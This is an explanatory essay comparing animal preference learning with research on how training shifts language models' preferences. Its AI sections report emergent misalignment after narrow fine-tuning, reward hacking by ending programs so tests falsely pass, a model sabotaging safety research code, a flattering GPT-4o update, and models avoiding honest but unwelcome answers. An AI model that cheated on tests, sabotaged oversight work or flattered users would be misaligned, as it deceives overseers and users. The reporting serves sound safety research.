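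The gap is real, but a little smaller than the bit counts suggest. One of the three ways out of each junction leads back the way the mouse came, and mice strongly prefer to keep going forwards, so choosing one dead end out of 64 takes only 6 bits. The mice were also learning before they had any reward. On its first trip into the labyrinth, almost every mouse went to a dead end and then walked straight home, often by a different route from the one it took in. By the time a mouse found the water, it may have had little left to learn except where the water was on its mental map.

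The mice already wanted water. They learned how to get it and came to value one place in the labyrinth, so the experiment also measures something narrower than the formation of a preference. Another ten mice had plenty of water in their cage and found none in the labyrinth, but the nine that explored it still spent 44% of their time there, so their interest in exploring seems to have needed no teaching.

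### The time between rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the number of trials an animal needs depends heavily on how far apart they are. They held thirsty mice's heads still, played a quarter-second tone and then delivered a drop of sugar water. A mouse had learned the connection once it began to lick at the tone, before the sugar came. The groups differed only in the gap between trials:

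| Gap between trials | Average trials to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of up to ten minutes between trials, the mice took about an hour and a half to learn, however many trials they had in that time. Leaving out nine trials in every ten made no difference. In the simple rule, making the gap ten times longer raised α roughly tenfold. The pattern did not hold for one-hour gaps, where it would have meant learning in 1.3 trials. Aversive learning followed the same pattern, since mice that received shocks three times as far apart learned to freeze after a third as many shocks.

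Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, but one minute apart, learned slowly, so fewer rewards per day did not explain the fast learning. Leaving these mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their last trial did not help. When trials were widely spaced, extra tones between them did not slow learning, and extra drops of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly, so that it took 12 trials.

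The time between rewards mattered more than the time between tones. When the team randomly left out half the rewards but kept the timing of the tones the same, mice learned after about 45 rewards instead of 94. They also licked less than half as much by the end, and two of the ten never learned to lick at the tone.

These results are hard to explain with temporal difference learning. Each pairing is one learning step, and nothing in the theory explains why a longer gap should make that step proportionally larger. Burke and colleagues also found that the dip in dopamine at a missing reward came later than the theory predicts. In theory, the dip should appear as soon as the mouse has learned that the tone predicts sugar. But dopamine responses to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, while dips at the missing reward appeared only after about 107.

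They propose instead that the brain works backwards from each reward to whatever came before it. When rewards are rare, the brain uses each one to learn about a longer stretch of experience, so each reward changes the animal's estimate more. This model fitted the data best, although the same group had developed it before the experiment. A temporal difference model came fairly close when they scaled its learning rate by hand, but it still needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart. The effect of spacing holds whichever model is right, at least for learning that a brief signal predicts sugar or a shock.

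Spacing may also explain part of the labyrinth result. Those mice earned 10 to 20 rewards in an hour, or one every three to six minutes. At that spacing, the relationship in the table implies roughly 16 to 31 trials to learn about a single tone, not far from the ten or so rewards the labyrinth mice needed. The number of trials is therefore a poor measure for comparing learning speeds unless we also know how much time separates the rewards.

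### When repulsive salt becomes attractive

All these animals learned from a reward or punishment that followed the cue. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed that a cue's attraction can change without any such experience. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, and the rat then received a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. Sugar water followed a lever on the opposite wall, and nothing followed a third. The rats did not have to press anything. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

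After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage, a state that laboratory rats on normal food have never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase.

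The rule for updating *V* cannot produce this result. Suppose the salt lever had a value of −1 after training, and salt is now worth +1 to the rat. If α is 0.3, one pleasant taste of salt after the lever would raise the lever's value to −0.4 and a second would raise it to 0.02, so the lever would need several pairings to become attractive. Until the first pairing, it would stay as repulsive as it was after training. The rats approached it before they had tasted the salt in their new state, so they cannot have learned from experience that the salt had become pleasant.

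The likeliest explanation is that they had learned two separate things about the lever, that it was unpleasant and that it meant a salty taste. The shortage of sodium changed what a salty taste was worth, and the lever's attraction changed with it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) represents such changes with a factor, κ, that depends on the state of the body. Leaving out a term for later rewards, the model gives

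present value = learned value + log κ.

When the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the present value equals the learned value. If the learned value is −1 and a shortage of sodium raises κ to 7.4, log κ is about 2 and the present value is about +1. The formula describes the reversal better than it explains it, because the modeller has to choose κ to fit the behaviour. κ also has to be specific to salt, because the sugar lever became no more attractive.

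It is debatable whether the rats acquired a new preference. When their sodium returned to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction within days, again without their tasting the concentrated salt. Their disposition to want salt when short of sodium lasted, but they presumably had that from birth. They had learned which lever went with salt, and the drugs then made them short of sodium. The experiment shows that an inherited preference can make a learned cue attractive at once, but it doesn't show how long that preference took to evolve.

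The effect may also be limited to cues. Robinson and Berridge note that rats in some earlier experiments did not work for salt in this state until they had tasted it again and found it pleasant. Those experiments relied on the rats' knowledge of what their actions would bring. A rat can therefore be drawn to a cue for salt before it has learned that salt is now worth working for.

Dopamine's role remains unclear. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016), rats ate their fill of one food. The dopamine signal for that food fell quickly and recovered when the rats were hungry again. This fits the idea that dopamine reflects a reward's current value. But in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, left salt-deprived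 animals wanting salt as much as before.

### What the genome has to supply

A rat's genes have to provide a way to detect a sodium shortage, which involves two hormones that act on receptors in the brain. They also have to provide taste cells for salt, and wiring that makes the taste of salt attractive when the hormone levels are high. A general ability to learn what predicts what can then make a metal lever attractive, even though the rat's genes contain nothing about levers. Smoke can become attractive in the same way, without any gene for liking it. Robinson and Berridge mention elephants in Kenya that reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke to a cave where they have found salt before.

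Taste aversion needs a different kind of preparation. A rat that falls ill has seen, heard and smelled hundreds of things in the past few hours, and it cannot tell from one experience which of them made it ill. If it were equally ready to suspect 256 possible causes, it would need 8 bits of information to pick the right one. If it suspects only the two things it ate, it needs 1 bit. The genome supplies the other 7 bits by limiting which causes the rat considers. Natural selection produced this limit over many generations, just as it can adjust the reward circuits themselves.

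Escape behaviour also combines innate preferences with learning. According to *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice that explore a new arena quickly learn its layout and then tend to flee to shelter by the shortest route, even the first time something threatens them. They have to learn where the walls are, but they do not have to learn by trial and error that long routes are dangerous.

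### A learning system and a steering system

In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), a chapter of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes extends this division to the whole brain. He assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, to a Learning Subsystem that learns from scratch over the animal's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem, whose circuits the genome specifies in detail. It contains the animal's innate drives and reactions, and it sends the Learning Subsystem its training signals. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the learning part to an artificial network that starts with random weights. Because of this similarity, some writers see lifetime learning as a closer analogue of training than evolution is.

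Byrnes's scheme accounts well for the salt experiment. The Learning Subsystem predicts a salty taste when the lever appears, and the Steering Subsystem, which monitors sodium, sets the value of that taste at that moment. The scheme also accounts for the mice with the transplanted bitter receptor, whose steering circuits assigned positive value to any signal from the sweet-detecting cells.

A recent preprint makes it harder to say where in the brain the learning takes place. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães et al., 2026) tested mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth. Normal mice learned a complicated route within a few rewards. So did mutant mice that had no neocortex or hippocampus, though they explored less efficiently and started to improve later. They remembered the task for weeks. This rules out a simpler version of Byrnes's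 idea, in which the cortex and hippocampus do all the fast learning and older parts of the brain only supply the drives. It does not refute Byrnes's own version, because his Learning Subsystem also includes structures that these mice still had.

The AI researcher Alex Turner drew a stronger conclusion in a 2022 essay, *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome*. People form concepts such as death and family through experience, and the cells that represent each concept differ from one brain to the next. The genome is fixed before this happens, so it cannot contain an instruction to make those particular cells unpleasant or rewarding. Turner infers that genes can directly specify only simpler things, such as reactions to sensory signals and the way the brain learns, and that preferences about anything more abstract must come from learning.

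Innate preferences for sweetness and salt are consistent with Turner's claim, since each begins with a type of taste cell whose connections the genome can specify. The salt experiment also supports the claim, but it suggests that the restriction may matter little in practice. Genes tied only to a taste changed the rats' attitude to a lever, because the rats had learned to connect the two. Genes can influence an animal's attitude to any concept in this way if the concept predicts a signal that genetically specified circuits can detect.

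Two of the cases above are harder to reconcile with Turner's argument. A female mouse memorises the smell of the male she mates with, and if she later meets a different male, her pregnancy may end. Her genome can't contain the smell of a mate she hasn't met, but it can set aside a specialised circuit for that memory and connect that circuit to the hormones that control pregnancy. The other case is a mouse's innate preference for the shortest escape route, which it works out from a learned map. Presumably inherited circuits compute the distance, so the genome can determine where in the brain the answer will appear.

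Turner's argument is therefore strongest for concepts that have no reserved place in the brain, such as money or justice. The genome would have to act on those indirectly, through sensory signals that the concept happens to predict. The argument is much weaker for kinds of information that every member of a species has needed for millions of years.

### Ten bits per second

If experience supplies most of what an animal comes to want, it would help to know how much information experience can supply. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character holds only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The world record for memorising a shuffled pack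 of cards is about 13 seconds, which works out at about 18 bits per second because the pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. Other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, while the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Even the full capacity of the genome would add only about a fifth to that. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells, could in principle store about 50,000 gigabytes, so storage probably doesn't limit human learning.

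Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain might absorb far more information without our noticing. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly rewired to match. But narrowing the range of expected angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only about 2 bits (log₂(180/40)). They accept that some other unconscious process could bypass the limit, though they know of no convincing candidate.

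Their figure measures how fast people can choose between actions, not how fast they form preferences. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts only distinctions that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. A typist who copies a manuscript for an hour processes about 36,000 bits, but may remember almost none of them and form no new preferences. The 4 gigabytes are an upper limit on everything a person could learn, including faces, facts and words, and nobody knows what share concerns preferences.

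The rate also doesn't limit how quickly a preference can change. The rats in the salt experiment reversed their response to the lever without receiving any new information about salt from outside. The labyrinth mice learned a 6-bit route in about an hour, an average of less than 0.002 bits per second, although they made about 2,000 decisions in that time.

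## How quickly trained language models change what they favour

An engineer can save copies of a network throughout its training, question each copy, and rerun the training with one change, which no one can do with a rat. In such experiments, a few thousand short examples have been enough to shift what a language model appears to favour. It is harder to establish how long the shifts last and whether the models come to pursue anything, partly because a model's answers about its preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask.

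### Measuring a model's preferences

The usual method is the forced choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly and swapped the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), choosing the numbers that best fitted the model's answers:

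P(model picks *x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time. When the formula predicts a model's answers well, the model has a fairly consistent ranking.

Another check is for cycles, in which a model picks a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a bicycle, and a bicycle over a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested produced one in less than 1% of sets.

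A model that only states a preference faces no consequences for its choice. Other researchers therefore make models act on their choices, or at least describe a situation in enough detail that the choice resembles a real decision. Wang and colleagues, for example, had models carry out the task they picked.

### How much the question matters

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. On a scale with four options, none of them neutral, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

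The model may still have a slight leaning that appears only when it has to take sides, and it may give neutral answers because it has learned to be even-handed on sensitive subjects. But a leaning that disappears when a third answer is available is a poor basis for calculating how many lives a model would trade.

Smaller changes to a prompt can also change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and varied only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had taken the same survey. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking the models to explain their reasoning first significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural traits.

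In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the largest Llama 3.1 model had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences no longer counted. When models could also give these answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisions for a reliable ranking.

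Making a model perform the task doesn't remove position bias. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 6 of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would pick the question in that position at least 76% of the time when both questions were equally attractive. The researchers corrected for this bias when they scored preferences, but not when they counted cycles. When they left out the biased models, capability was no longer significantly linked to consistency in choices among occupational tasks.

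These biases matter less when researchers ask the same model identical questions before and after training, since the format affects both sets of answers. The comparison can still mislead if training changes how the model responds to the format, for instance by making it more likely to choose a neutral option.

### Broad changes from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming. The original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Even a message like "I am bored" could draw a harmful reply, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What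 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. It therefore seems to have depended mainly on what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the original version was secretly harming its users.

Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the effect occurs in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models when researchers train the whole network, and that a single rank-1 adapter can also produce it.

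An adapter's rank is the number of independent patterns it can add to the output of a weight matrix. A rank-1 adapter for a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights consists of two lists of 5,000 numbers. Multiplying them together changes all 25 million weights, but the adapter can add only one pattern, more strongly for some inputs than others. Adding one such pattern was enough to make a model's answers worse on many unrelated subjects.

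Turner, Soligo and colleagues also examined copies of the network from different points in training. With a rank-1 adapter, the direction of the added pattern changed abruptly, and the network became more likely to give harmful answers at about the same point. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, a model's answers to other questions usually got worse gradually as its error on the training examples fell.

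Given the link with training error, comparing datasets after a fixed number of steps can mislead, since one may seem more harmful only because the model learns it faster. Zhang and colleagues also varied the step size schedule to see whether the model could learn risky financial advice equally well but behave better on other subjects. They found no meaningful difference between the runs.

### Old dispositions or new ones

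A few thousand examples can hardly teach a model what malice is. A common explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model to write as many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice makes those characters more likely. OpenAI researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with such characters, and these patterns became stronger in misaligned models. Gilg and colleagues reversed their model's preferences by prompting it to play an evil character, which also fits this explanation because it took no further training.

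Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that general misalignment is easier for a network to learn than misalignment confined to one subject. To train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. This would make sense if the network already had a general disposition that training could strengthen, whereas giving bad advice only about medicine, for example, would also require it to learn an exception.

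Another possibility is that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training, so that tendencies from pretraining return. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this by training models on the same chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, with either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answers. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, so bad content can't be the whole explanation.

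Fine-tuning did more than bring back the pretrained model's old tendencies. If it had done only that, the fine-tuned model should have behaved badly on the same questions as the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues found average correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between the two models' scores across questions, so one model's scores can account for about 4–9% of the variation in the other's. Typical scores also usually differed between the two models, and the pattern across questions depended on the training data.

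The network's internal activity before fine-tuning was a better predictor. Zhang and colleagues used the activity produced by a question alone to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. However, this activity also reflects what the question is about, and a question about medicines gives a model more chance to cause harm than one about spelling. The prediction may therefore depend on the subject of the question and have little to do with any disposition in the network.

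There is good evidence that existing knowledge and tendencies make these changes quick. This evidence does not show that training can only select among complete characters formed in pretraining. The researchers also could not easily have detected an entirely new disposition, because they looked for harmful behaviour that is common in human writing.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model could pass a preference to another through data that did not mention it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect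 generally required the teacher and student to come from the same original model.

They also gave a mathematical reason why imitation might have such side effects. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, and let *J* be the table of how much each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

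Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap cannot be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. But the proof assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights. The owl-loving teacher had only received a prompt, so the proof does not directly explain that experiment. Moving towards the teacher's weights also does not guarantee that the student will acquire any particular preference.

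Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how robust the effect is in models whose weights are public. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 10,000 number sequences and collected 5,000 answers to questions about its favourite animal. The original model mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The results for students of a wolf-loving teacher depended on the rank of the adapter and on the opening instruction, which told the model that it was either Qwen or ChatGPT:

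| Name in training | Name in test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

A model trained with the ChatGPT instruction and a rank-8 adapter almost always mentioned a wolf under that instruction and almost never did when told it was Qwen. In the version trained as Qwen, most of the effect for cats and eagles came from the adapter's action on the word "Qwen" in the instruction. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained the whole network. They suggest that a network may match the teacher's numbers either by taking on the preference that produced them or by learning the numbers separately, though they do not know why different runs lead to different solutions.

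Nief and colleagues claim more in their title than their evidence supports. They could not test the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the strongest effects, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated a related effect in a small image-recognition network without using an adapter. Nief and colleagues' results do show how misleading a single test can be. With one opening instruction, training on 10,000 number sequences seems to have created a near-total preference for wolves, but with another it seems to have removed any interest in wolves.

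### When expressed values appear in training

Fine-tuning experiments start with a finished model, so they cannot show when it acquired the values it already expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four pretrained Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning and then through training on human preferences. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

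Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When the 3-billion-weight Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, neutral answers hardly increased, but supportive answers rose by 15 points. These shifts were in line with the data, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach views on immigration.

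Some of this early change may be in how the model answers rather than in what it favours. A pretrained model continues text and may not answer a question it is given, so learning to reply like a chatbot will change how a classifier labels its views. A model can also learn to give balanced answers about immigration without favouring any outcome.

The second stage, preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods, PPO, SimPO and DPO, on standard datasets and concluded that they changed the models' values very little. But on climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 20 percentage points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, compared with only 1 with DPO.

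A model can learn little about values from the standard datasets, because the better and worse answers usually take the same position and differ in style or length. If both answers support immigration, the model can't learn from comparing them whether to support it. Bhatia and colleagues therefore created pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answer as better in one version of the data and the opposing answer as better in the other. With the supportive answers marked as better, DPO raised the share of supportive answers about immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO left the share almost unchanged in both versions.

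PPO's result has a simple explanation. It trains the model to maximise

reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

so the model gives up reward if its answers become too different from those it gave before this stage. With a lower β, the model's values shifted further. How fast a model's values change therefore depends partly on a number the developer chooses, even when the data stay the same. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning was the main source of safe behaviour in Google's Gemini models.

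### Learning to cheat

Reinforcement learning can change behaviour in ways that developers did not reward directly. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. When passing tests is used as a proxy for writing working code, a model may learn to end the program early in a way that makes the tests report success.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in programming tasks from its own model training. Its researchers gave a pretrained model additional text that described ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where they knew those methods would work. The model's scores on several tests of misalignment rose sharply when it learned to cheat, although no reward depended on those tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

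In another version, the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated but showed much less of the wider misalignment. This result, like the security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, suggests that an action's meaning in context affects what else the model learns from it. Low bandwidth did not prevent a broad change here, probably because the network already associated cheating with other bad behaviour.

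The study shows that a model can change broadly as it learns a specific skill in realistic training, but not how often this happens. The researchers supplied descriptions of the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks worked. A model that had to discover the tricks for itself might take much longer to start cheating, or might never start.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a widely used model, changed in a similar way when OpenAI updated it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

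OpenAI said it had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The model had done well in automatic tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's checks before release did not include a specific test for flattery.

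User approval is a plausible proxy for helpfulness, since people often approve of helpful answers. But the episode does not establish that GPT-4o favoured approval itself. It may only have learned to write flattering replies. One test might be to give the model a user who makes clear that they rate only harsh criticism highly. If the model favoured approval, it should criticise this user, but if it had only learned to flatter, it should praise them as usual.

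The dates also do not show how fast the tendency formed, because OpenAI did not publish the number of examples or training steps. The withdrawal is not evidence that a model can quickly unlearn flattery, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the network.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 20 models and found what may be a less obvious form of the same tendency. The models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given a choice between such a question and an otherwise similar one, the average model would choose the first about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against open flattery may have hidden the tendency rather than removed it. They did not test earlier versions of the models, so the avoidance may equally have existed before that training.

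### How long a change lasts

A change that takes a few thousand examples to produce may take fewer to reverse. The OpenAI researchers who studied the malicious characters found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behaviour. Further training can also weaken safety training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models somewhat less safe.

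The values that Bhatia and colleagues' models acquired in supervised fine-tuning often survived the next stage of training, probably in part because most of the later examples did little to push the models towards different values. When the researchers used examples that did, DPO changed the same values substantially. A preference's survival through further training is therefore weak evidence that it is stable, unless that training pushed against it.

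A change may also disappear in one situation and persist in another. After Anthropic's model had learned to cheat, ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in some longer tasks where it acted on its own. Testing it only in conversation would have missed the remaining misalignment.

The wolf-loving model's preference is conditional, like the salt-deprived rats' interest in the lever. The disposition can last as long as the model's weights do, but it depends on the name in an instruction, and that name has no sensible connection with wolves.

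### From consistent answers to goals

Even a lasting change in a model's answers would not show that it has a stable objective. Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of one by comparing models of different ability. The more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and their answers fitted a single set of utilities more closely. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. They also placed a lower value on futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed.

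These results come from finished models, so they do not show how many training steps consistent preferences take to form. More capable models differ from weaker ones in data and later training as well as size. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences of capable models resemble one another because their pretraining data are similar. Wang and colleagues confirmed the link between capability and consistency in choices among questions, but they had no access to pretrained versions and could not tell which stage of training was responsible.

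One of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the devaluation test for rats. They described 20 situations, each with two starting points that could lead to either of two outcomes. If one starting point leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other 20%, a model that values the good outcome at 1 and the bad one at 0 should value the starting points at 0.7 and 0.2. More capable models gave answers that fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models valued the starting points for where they would normally lead. But the models only chose between descriptions. The experiment did not test whether a model would abandon a course of action that no longer led to the outcome it favoured, as a rat in a devaluation test has to stop pressing the lever.

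## Does a faster process produce more complex preferences?

Training can shift what a language model favours within a few thousand examples, whereas breeders need ten or more generations to make a similar change in foxes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that gradient descent takes in so much more information than natural selection that it can produce complicated preferences where selection could produce only simple ones. Their estimate of the information is sound for pretraining, but it does not follow that the resulting preferences will be more complex.

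### Friendship as a cheap solution

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares begin by noting that natural selection can only change genes, and that a small set of genes has to produce an entire brain. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. Selection could in principle have produced people who acted friendly when it benefited them and betrayed others when it was safe, but that would have required very long genetic instructions. Genes that made people actually care about their friends had much the same effect and took far less information.

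They explain honesty in the same way, and add that people had to appear honest long before they were clever enough to work out when they could get away with a lie. At that stage, someone who simply disliked lying could do better than someone who lied and misjudged the risk.

Gradient descent computes a separate adjustment for every weight, so it can store an enormous number of special cases, such as a suitable friendly reply for each kind of conversation. A network could therefore learn to look friendly in every situation that training covers without acquiring anything like friendship. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even training a network in an exact copy of our ancestors' environment would probably give it different values from ours. They do not expect training on human text to give it our values either, because a model can predict what people say without sharing their state of mind,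 as when it predicts the words of someone who is drunk or friendly.

Another supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, applies the argument to sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, pretending for a moment to be someone else. The pretence partly affected their own feelings, which would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. This solution was easy to reach because the brain doing the predicting resembled the brain it was predicting. A new network lacks that resemblance and has to learn about people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the story is oversimplified, but it illustrates how much the difficulty of reaching a solution depends on what a system already contains.

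### Breadth and depth

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, and claim only that it searches a much wider range of solutions.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the networks they discuss can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, passes each token through 126 layers. Each layer performs about four operations in sequence, so a token goes through roughly 500 steps, although billions of calculations run in parallel. For a longer chain of reasoning, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back. They offer the "wild guess" that language models of 2024 were huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures among them. Yudkowsky and Soares were less sure of this by August 2025, when many models wrote out long chains of reasoning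 before answering.

Lastly, they concede that natural selection sometimes finds more fundamental solutions, because it can change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a design that engineers have fixed.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of this sort between two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed from. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the first one's picture exactly. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, which let them see how each network built up the image. The evolved network used mostly separate, reusable parts, while the trained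 one split single features between many neurons and mixed unrelated features together. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network was far better at producing meaningful variations on the skull.

Two systems can therefore behave identically while one has a single disposition and the other has a collection of unconnected habits. A model might be honest about medicine for one reason and about programming for another, so changing the first reason would not affect its honesty about programming. But the experiment does not show that gradient descent caused the tangled structure, because Picbreeder also had no fixed target, and its networks started small and gained neurons as they evolved. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a fixed target would often produce the same structure, and that gradient descent might avoid it if it searched for novelty instead.

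### A thousand batches against a thousand generations

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of tokens than selection writes into genes in a thousand generations. They put selection among our ancestors at a handful of bits per generation. For the limits on selection they refer to a 1966 book by the biologist George Williams, which predates the work on recombination and weak selection that raised the theoretical ceiling. Their claim therefore has to pass two tests:

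| A thousand steps of | Assumptions | Information |
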